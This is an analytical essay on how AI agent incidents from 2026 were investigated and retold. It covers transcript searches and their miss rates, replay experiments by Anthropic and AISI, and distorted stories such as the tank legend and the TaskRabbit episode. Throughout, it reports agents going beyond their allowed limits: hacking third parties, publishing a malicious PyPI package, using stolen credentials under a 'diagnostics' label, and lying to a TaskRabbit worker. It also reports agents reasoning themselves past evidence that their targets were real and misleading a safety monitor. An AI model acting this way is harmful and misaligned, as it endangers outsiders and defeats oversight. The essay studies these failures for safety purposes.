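The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human. Other AI agents then read the flagged passages and wrote well over a thousand pages about them. People could not have covered this material in that time, and the investigators were open about the drawbacks of working so fast.

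One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not realise this for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. In the subtlest mistake, two AI agents took on the point of view of the agent they were studying, which had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had labelled the change as routine diagnostics. The first agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The second, which reviewed the case for the investigators, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

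The investigators saw no sign that their AI readers were lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

Checking by hand works well for passages the AI readers have flagged. A person can open the passage, see whether it exists and judge whether it supports the summary. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. A person can also correct a summary that is too favorable this way if they read enough of the surrounding transcript. This was often hard because the agents wrote in compressed jargon that made little sense out of context.

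If the readers had missed another 20 agents that considered alerting a human, checking the ten hits carefully would not have revealed them. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts can help find such misses, but this has limits too. If a person reads 60 of them in full and finds nothing, the behaviour could still be present in about 5% of the rest, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number read), or some 60 of the 1,300 transcripts. That result would support a claim about what most agents did, but not a claim that no agent did a particular thing. Few people could read even 60 transcripts in full, because each is several million tokens long.

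Hand-checking also cannot recover lost records or make up for analysis that nobody had time to read. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators wrote that they had not had time to read and use much of the final output. Findings that rest on simple text searches, such as which agents used the board, are probably more reliable than those that required an AI reader to judge an agent's intentions. Anthropic similarly trusted its own AI graders more for comparisons between two conditions than for absolute rates. A grader that misses half of all cases can still show which of two groups has more, as long as it misses about the same share in both.

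### Anthropic's widening search

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It published them on 30 July.

The company had relied on AI agents to speed up the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the incomplete search had also led the company to date the start of the problem about three months too late.

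Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

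The wider search was the right response to the July failure, because the fourth incident was in transcripts that the first scan never examined. But searching more transcripts doesn't make an AI reader better at recognising an incident. The other roughly 472 million transcripts also never reached Claude, so finding any incidents in them depended entirely on the first stage.

### What "we found no others" means

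The value of such a sentence depends on the search's miss rate *m*, the chance that it overlooks an incident that exists. If there are *k* undiscovered incidents and the search overlooks each one independently, the chance that it finds none of them is *m*^*k*. The rates below are assumptions for illustration.

| Miss rate | Chance of finding none if three more exist | Hidden incidents needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
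|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 33% | 4% | 3 |
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 80% | 51% | 14 |

If a search misses 10% of incidents, finding nothing is strong evidence that there are not several more, though it could still have missed one. If it misses 80%, there could be a dozen more. Misses also accumulate across the stages of a search. If the first stage misses 5% of incidents and the second misses 20% of the rest, the search catches 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, so its overall miss rate is 24%.

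Anthropic's search found all four known incidents, but this is only mildly reassuring. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed Anthropic's search also already knew what those four incidents looked like, which probably made them easier to find.

Anthropic also checked whether a different tool, a monitor meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have flagged its three main incidents. It would have caught two, but probably not the one with the PyPI package, which Anthropic considered the most concerning. In that incident, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and about 50% once Anthropic removed the written reasoning. This was not the tool that searched the 481 million transcripts, so the test doesn't measure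 that search's miss rate, but it suggests that missed incidents may have something in common. If the same claim misleads a reader every time, the misses are not independent, and the table is too optimistic.

Reading a random sample by hand would hardly help here, because serious incidents are so rare. If people read 3,000 of the transcripts that were never escalated and found no incidents, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, or about 470,000 incidents. A better method is to hide transcripts of known or staged incidents among ordinary ones and count how many the search finds. If it finds 47 out of 50, it probably misses fewer than about 15% of incidents like the planted ones, though it might do much worse on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

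Anthropic's September statement covered only cases of "similar or worse severity", so anyone who shortened it to "no others" was wrong. A month later, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company had disclosed further cases, which it regarded as less severe than some of its earlier ones. In one, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police department said that Anthropic discovered this only on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of its search. The search may have rated the run as too minor, overlooked it or never included it, and each of these would need a different fix.

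At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that it had done "an initial scan" of its own evaluations and "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in them, and it promised a more detailed update. Both qualifiers are honest, but a reader can't calculate anything from them. A fuller statement would give the number of transcripts, their dates and the systems they came from, the search method and how many planted cases it found, the lowest severity that counted as a finding, and anything that wasn't searched.

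## Testing explanations of why it happened

A complete, correctly dated timeline can still leave readers with the wrong idea of why things happened. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an internal research model spent hundreds of actions attacking systems unrelated to its exercise. Then it noticed the name of a real company, wrote that the company was out of scope, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model many times from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the model stopped because it had realised its target was real.

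Recognising the company mattered, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real name with a fictitious one, but it usually wasn't enough to make the model stop. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. If they weren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

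Any explanation of an incident is partly a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The record of what did happen can suggest such a claim but can't confirm it.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how an event ended makes weak explanations of it look strong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In the first experiment, participants read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about what had happened, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome on the list was the real one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

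Participants who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among those who didn't know the outcome and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so better knowledge of history can't account for the difference. The outcome participants were told also affected which facts in the description they thought relevant.

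Trying to ignore the outcome does not solve the problem. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, or to answer as they thought others who didn't know it would. They still rated the outcome as more likely than people who really didn't know it did.

Anyone who reads that OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June after an alert already knows about the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later, so the alert looks like an obvious warning. How obvious it was at the time depends on how many similar alerts the staff received in an ordinary month and how many of those turned out to be harmless. A report should include those numbers if anyone has them. Investigators can also give a colleague only the record up to the decision and ask what he or she would have done.

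### Root causes and contributing factors

In root cause analysis, which hospitals took from engineering, investigators keep asking why an event happened until they reach something they can fix. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the name is misleading because it suggests that an event has one underlying cause, or very few. Investigators then tend to write a simple linear story and leave out how several conditions interacted. The paper also argues that these investigations often lead to weak remedies, such as reminders and training, and rarely look beyond one incident at one organisation.

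The incident from January 2026 that Anthropic found late shows how arbitrary the choice of a root cause can be. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to quit, but the command for quitting failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet, got into a third party's machine and collected passwords there. An investigator who keeps asking why could stop at the clashing address, the broken command, the open internet connection or the model's failure to check whether it had permission, and a different team would have to fix each one.

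Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for avoiding this choice, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). In the *CAST Handbook* (2019), she treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first identify the hazard the system was supposed to prevent. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything responsible for preventing it, from the equipment up to managers and regulators. For each, they ask what it was supposed to do, what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affected the whole system, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.

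For Anthropic's incidents, the diagram would include the outside company that built the exercises, the staff who ran them without the usual cyber safeguards, whoever monitored the runs, and the people who trained the models. It would also include whoever wrote the prompts, none of which specified which systems were in scope. Leveson would ask why that omission seemed reasonable. Presumably the writers thought the models couldn't reach any other systems, and the omission would have been harmless if the isolation had worked. A search for a single root cause could easily miss this, because neither the prompts nor the faulty isolation explains the incidents on its own.

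Mapping factors can produce a very long list in which every item "contributed", even though some factors matter far more than others. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet, and it is hard to think of another single change that would have prevented all four. That is a good reason to fix the isolation first. It is less useful to someone who wants to use the same models for work that requires internet access, because they need to know which factors changed the models' behaviour, and by how much.

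If AI investigators still have the model and the transcript, they can come close to repeating an incident with one thing changed, which hospital investigators can't do with an operation.

### Anthropic's July explanation and its September revision

The worst of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was instructed to break into a fictional company's systems and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let it get online within about 30 actions. It had read that someone at the company regularly installed a particular Python package, and that nobody had registered a package under that name on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under the name and wait for it to be installed.

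The model then took more than a thousand actions trying to sign up, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside machines installed it, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that ran it.

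On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements, and that it had hurried to disclose the incidents. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also described the models as reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

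The difference matters to people who run similar tests. If the models had attacked only because they mistakenly believed their targets were simulated, clearer labels and better isolation would largely solve the problem, and their developer would have little reason to change how it trained them. It would have been safer in July to say that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were simulated, and that nobody had yet tested whether it would have stopped if it had believed they were real.

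The July explanation fitted the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 even less well. That model had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's, and in its reasoning it had described the people in the company's database as real users. When Anthropic asked it at various points in the transcript whether the company was real, 89% of its answers were yes. It also answered in 75% of cases that it had permission to access the system, so if it made a mistake, the mistake was about permission.

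### How to replay a transcript

The main method behind the September revision is resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a moment shortly before the action that needs explaining, and remove everything after it.
2. Run the model from that moment many times without any other change. A model's output varies from run to run, so this gives a rate for the action.
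3. Change one thing in the transcript, such as a line in a tool's output, and run the model many times again.
4. If the runs last for more than one step, supply made-up tool results so that the model can't touch the real internet. Anthropic had another Claude model write them.
5. Have a grader, usually an AI model too, decide which runs contain the action, and compare the rates.

The effect of an edit is the action rate after the edit minus the rate before it:

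effect = rate with the edit − rate without the edit

A negative effect means the edit made the action rarer. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unedited runs. When Anthropic added a banner to the site's output stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, an effect of −46 percentage points. In most of the remaining cases, the model only read pages or data. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already accepted that the company was real.

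The method is most useful when investigators decide beforehand what result would count against their explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less.

### What the replays of the PyPI incident showed

Anthropic tested this at two moments early in the run, when Mythos 5 was still exploring and when it was about to commit to the malicious package. The edits added signs of a real network, such as genuine-looking certificate details. At the later moment, they raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But its actions hardly changed with the edits. It went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs from the later moment and roughly 74% to 89% from the earlier one, with or without them. In one run, it wrote that it might be dealing with the real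 package index and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The model could also recognise the evidence when shown it in isolation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled only three of the outputs, or about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

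This comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question unprompted. But leaving out the 27% where it said nothing makes little difference, since the share is still only about 1.4%. A better objection is that context should affect how anyone reads evidence. A pilot who knows she is in a flight simulator is right to treat the runway she sees as a picture. Mythos 5's instructions said that it was offline, so it had some reason to assume a simulation at first. The 79% shows that the model could read the signs, but not how much it should have trusted them over what it had been told.

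The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Signs that it was on the real internet had been accumulating all that time, so if the model had been answering based on the evidence, it should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

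One edit did stop the model from going ahead with the upload by its original route in any run. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that a host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of the runs, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. If the rate without the edit was the same 45% or so, the edit lowered it by about 45 points. So the July explanation wasn't entirely wrong, since certainty that the target was real did affect the model's behavior. But the added line may have worked both by establishing that the host was real and by hinting that it was off limits, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

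Instructions about scope also had large effects. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

| Model | Edit | Rate before | Rate after | Effect (points) |
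|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real, at the later moment | about 45% | about 45% | about 0 |
| Mythos 5 | Scope reminder, last thing read | 100% | 10% | −90 |
| Mythos 5 | Scope reminder, three turns old | 100% | 60% | −40 |
| Opus 4.7 | Record of a long-established business | 69% | 67% | −2 |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner stating that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% | −46 |
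| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% | −69 |

Anthropic calls the fading of the reminder a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. That is plausible, but the test may exaggerate it. The turns after the reminder probably came from the original transcript, in which case the model's context showed that it had already ignored the instruction three times. In a live run, the model would usually have stopped at once, so its context would not have included those turns.

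Another experiment suggests that timing matters. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every run, the model then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When runs started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. A working exit would probably have prevented that incident, and perhaps the one in January.

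None of this establishes that Mythos 5 secretly knew the targets were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%). When it had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up descriptions. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Writing "it knew they were real" would therefore go beyond the evidence, as July's "it believed the targets were simulated" did.

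### Two replays of the UK incident

The agent in AISI's most serious run, also Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A writer could find a sentence in its written reasoning to support almost any explanation he or she already preferred. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model rejected one method early on because it would cause real-world harm, then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote that "the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

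AISI and Anthropic each replayed the incident, and both first published their results on 23 October 2026. The two teams wrote separate analyses, although Kumari called this a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The teams did share transcripts and discuss their findings, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two teams working in isolation.

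Järviniemi and colleagues, working at AISI, used compaction, in which a model on a long task replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. They stopped the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, had the model's work so far summarised, and edited the summary. The edits suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays, the model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. In others, the researchers asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

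After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly prevented far more attacks than the 16 edits about the facts.

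Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same run, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the assessment's main figures. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays. When Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack began, adding a warning that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model chose to stop in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

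Anthropic's warning worked and AISI's 16 edits did not, most likely because of timing. AISI edited the summary when the plan was already set and the model was about to submit the code, while Anthropic's successful edit came before the attack. Anthropic again attributed the difference to momentum, and thought the model's own progress notes had led it to treat its approach as sound. But the edits also differed in content, since Anthropic's warning was about harm and most of AISI's edits were about who the maintainer was. Inserting the same text at both points would show how much of the difference was due to timing.

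Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

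Hindsight may have influenced this list. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they decided which arguments were invalid, and a bad argument for the right answer is easy to overlook. Hindsight can't explain why Mythos 5 did worse than other models, since the researchers used the same list for all of them, but it does weaken the point that every invalid argument favoured the same side.

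Motivated reasoning also can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. In many of the others, the model did not consider real-world harm, so there was no concern to rationalize away. Carelessness seems to describe those runs better and would call for a different remedy.

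Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a gap between what they answered and what they did, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Anthropic had the same difficulty in its September work, where a general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a specific question about the internet. A report that quotes a model's answer should also quote the question.

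### How far to trust a replay

A replay covers only part of a run. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the malicious package, the model had already taken more than 60 actions, which may have made the next one more likely. The experiment can help explain why the model took that step, but not how it came to consider it. Anthropic and AISI also built full simulations, in which models start from a fresh scenario. These avoid the problem but don't reproduce the actual incident.

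Someone also has to make up the tool results in a replay, and a model may notice. If it correctly writes that its surroundings are simulated, an attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason. A model may instead behave well because it suspects a test of its conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in such a test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much its behaviour had really improved.

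Inserting even a neutral sentence into a model's reasoning can change what it does. Anthropic inserted sentences into the internal research model's reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped. A sentence asserting that the environment was real made the model stop in every run, and one asserting that it was simulated made it stop in none. But a neutral sentence also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% with no insertion to 14%. The right comparison for an inserted sentence is therefore a run with a neutral one, which puts the effect of asserting that the environment was real at 86 percentage points instead of 94.5.

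Rates also depend on what the grader counts. In two of Anthropic's experiments, runs started from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs in one experiment and went ahead in about 77% in the other. The experiments differed in length and probably in what counted as going ahead, so neither figure is the definitive rate at which Mythos 5 does this, and subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful effect.

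That second experiment kept the transcript the same and changed the model, which helps separate the model's contribution from the situation's. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never went ahead from that point, so the situation did not make the attack inevitable. But Opus 5 was not safer in every situation. When it was placed in the internal research model's transcript, just before that model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time.

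Replays can show what would have changed a model's behaviour in the moment, but not how it came to behave that way. To investigate this, Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms had occurred in training but did not become more common as it went on, which is evidence against the simple theory that training had been rewarding them. Anthropic concluded, partly from a later training experiment, that leaving out some exercises in accepting failure had probably contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, but acknowledged they had only indirect evidence.

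The main model in the Hugging Face break-in has been deactivated, so someone with the transcripts could replay only the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other agents, explanations of why they acted are still based on what they did and wrote.

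## How accounts gain details and motives the evidence does not support

Most people who hear about an AI incident never read the report. They learn about it from a news story, a summary or a talk, and the account usually changes a little each time someone passes it on. The people who change it are rarely lying; they leave out what looks like background and add what seems to be missing from the story.

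The test setup is often the first detail that retellings leave out. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to email at invented companies, and some of them blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Anthropic has since described these as harmful actions "in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage, and murder". The title of Blockport's article *Anthropic: Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining* suggests that real engineers had received threats, although the text explains that the tests were simulated. A summary line in Blaze Media's *This Big Tech company promises safe AI for all* refers to "user blackmail" by the model, although the target was not a user, and the article mentions the fictional settings only much further down.

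Accounts may also present a prompted act as spontaneous, or a hypothetical as a real event. Writers may supply a motive when they don't know why an agent acted, or merge several runs into one because a single run is easier to follow.

Unsupported details can also make an event look milder. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September report in which Anthropic withdrew its claim about what its models had believed. The article still says that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". Anthropic had found biased reasoning, but the article describes an honest mistake.

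### The neural network and the tanks

One of the oldest cautionary tales in machine learning goes roughly like this. The US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It worked perfectly until the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, when it did no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the original tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days.

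Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the tank story and traces them back to a question raised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not say that anyone had checked this.

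Branwen thinks the speakers came from a team that included Laveen Kanal, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. That team's image processing removed overall differences in brightness, so its network probably could not have made the mistake. The Army then classified the team's final reports, so the team could not publish the results.

The story was in print by 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Jeff Kaufman, who described his search for the story's source in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus left out the words "the legend of" when he retold it in a book that year. Kaufman had found a military image collection that looked like the original study, but ruled it out because the 1992 version was older than the collection.

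Later writers kept the moral but changed most of the details. The Dreyfus brothers put the tanks in the sunny pictures, while a 1998 version put them in the cloudy ones and specified 200 photographs, half of them locked in a vault. A university lecture moved the events to the 1991 Gulf War and described robot tanks firing wildly on hazy days. In 2011 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed the failure on how two rolls of film had been developed. A computing textbook presented the story as a real military project, without any caveat.

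Branwen's account of the origin is partly guesswork too. Fredkin was writing from memory after fifty years, nobody has confirmed that he was listening to Kanal's team, and Branwen is only suggesting that someone in the audience repeated his question as fact. The case against the popular version is stronger. The events it describes probably never happened, since decades of retelling have produced many contradictory details and no original source.

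People used the story to teach that a network learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what its designers had in mind. Documented cases support that lesson. In one that Branwen cites, researchers found that an older kind of image classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. But the story exaggerates how badly such systems fail. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, the accuracy of a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of images fell from 57% on that collection to 36% on another. That is a serious loss, but the program had still learned something about cars.

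Even a real example used to replace the tank story can be misreported. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by looking for snow, to test whether people could spot the fault with the help of an explanation tool. Branwen found a writer describing it the next year as a network that had simply learned the wrong thing. Anyone who used this version to estimate how often networks go wrong by accident would be counting a deliberate fault.

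### The drone that killed its operator

The tank story began as a question and was being told as fact about thirty years later, but a story about a military drone made that change in a single talk. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. In his account, the drone got points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After the trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

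The society published a summary of the talk, and news outlets around the world picked it up. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Some headlines added to the error by leaving out that the story described a simulation, but the main error was in Hamilton's original account. A journalist who checked a draft against the society's summary would have found that they agreed. To catch the error, someone had to ask Hamilton for a record of the test, such as its date or a log. The detail about the communications tower probably made people less inclined to ask, because a failed fix followed by a second surprise sounds like something an engineer experienced.

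The story was supposed to show that a system rewarded for reaching a goal may act against the person who can stop it. Hamilton's correction doesn't weaken the reasoning behind that claim. But many people took the story as evidence that a real training run had produced the behaviour, and it can no longer be used that way.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and test results. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran one of the tests. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the researcher prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.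 It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which could not do so itself. In the popular version, which leaves out both facts, GPT-4 decided on its own to hire a human and then tricked him. Melanie Mitchell had made much the same points in 2023, and on her reading the model was far less independent than the press suggested.

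Summerfield and colleagues add that the prompts and transcript are not public, so nobody can tell what hints the researcher gave. That seems overstated, because the evaluators published a log of the exchange. In it, the researcher supplies the website and does the browsing, but GPT-4 makes up the excuse about poor eyesight. The correction therefore refutes the claim that GPT-4 planned to hire someone, but not the claim that it lied.

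The evidence still supports the claim that a model working on a task may deceive a person without anyone telling it to. In the popular version, GPT-4 could also arrange such things for itself, but OpenAI reported that evaluators in the same evaluation had found it ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. The AISI incident is now a better example of an agent deceiving a stranger, because two teams have examined the transcript.

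### Apes and anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI when they wrote the paper, see the TaskRabbit story as one example of a wider problem. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

At first the apes seemed to do very well. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But the researchers wrote down the feats that impressed them without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and reviewed the videos. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence"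 had 16 signs and was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In the blackmail study, for example, the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. In a chess study, the researchers defined cheating to include merely unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues did accept that study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, that it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

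They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". A model can play many roles, they argue, and playing one does not show that it has the character's motives, just as playing a gangster convincingly does not show that an actor wants to hurt anyone. They prefer the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. For example, if a model can tell test transcripts from ordinary ones, that shows it can sort transcripts, but not yet that it knows when it is being tested.

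The best reply is that, for safety, conduct matters even if nobody can establish the motive. An agent that is only playing a role may still have working credentials. Whether AISI's agent had a hidden goal or was playing a hacker would make little difference to the maintainer it targeted. Nor does anyone need a baseline to show that something can happen. "Water bird" might have been two unrelated signs, but nobody submits malicious code to a stranger's project by chance. One well-documented case is enough for an existence proof, and one of the criticised deception studies claimed to offer only that.

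Summerfield and colleagues said that scheming might well occur, and wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously. The 2026 incidents resolve some of their doubts about what agents will do outside contrived scenarios. Their criticism of language about motives holds up better. AISI and Anthropic replayed their incidents with the kind of control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and found biased reasoning in some runs and no thought of harm in others. "Scheming" would have been a poor description of most of what they found.

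Preferring the simplest explanation can also lead a writer to claim more than the evidence supports. "The model made a mistake" and "the model lied" are both claims about why the model did something, so both need evidence, even though the first sounds more cautious.

### The visa forms and the police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Journalists had to get the missing details from the police, officials and each other.

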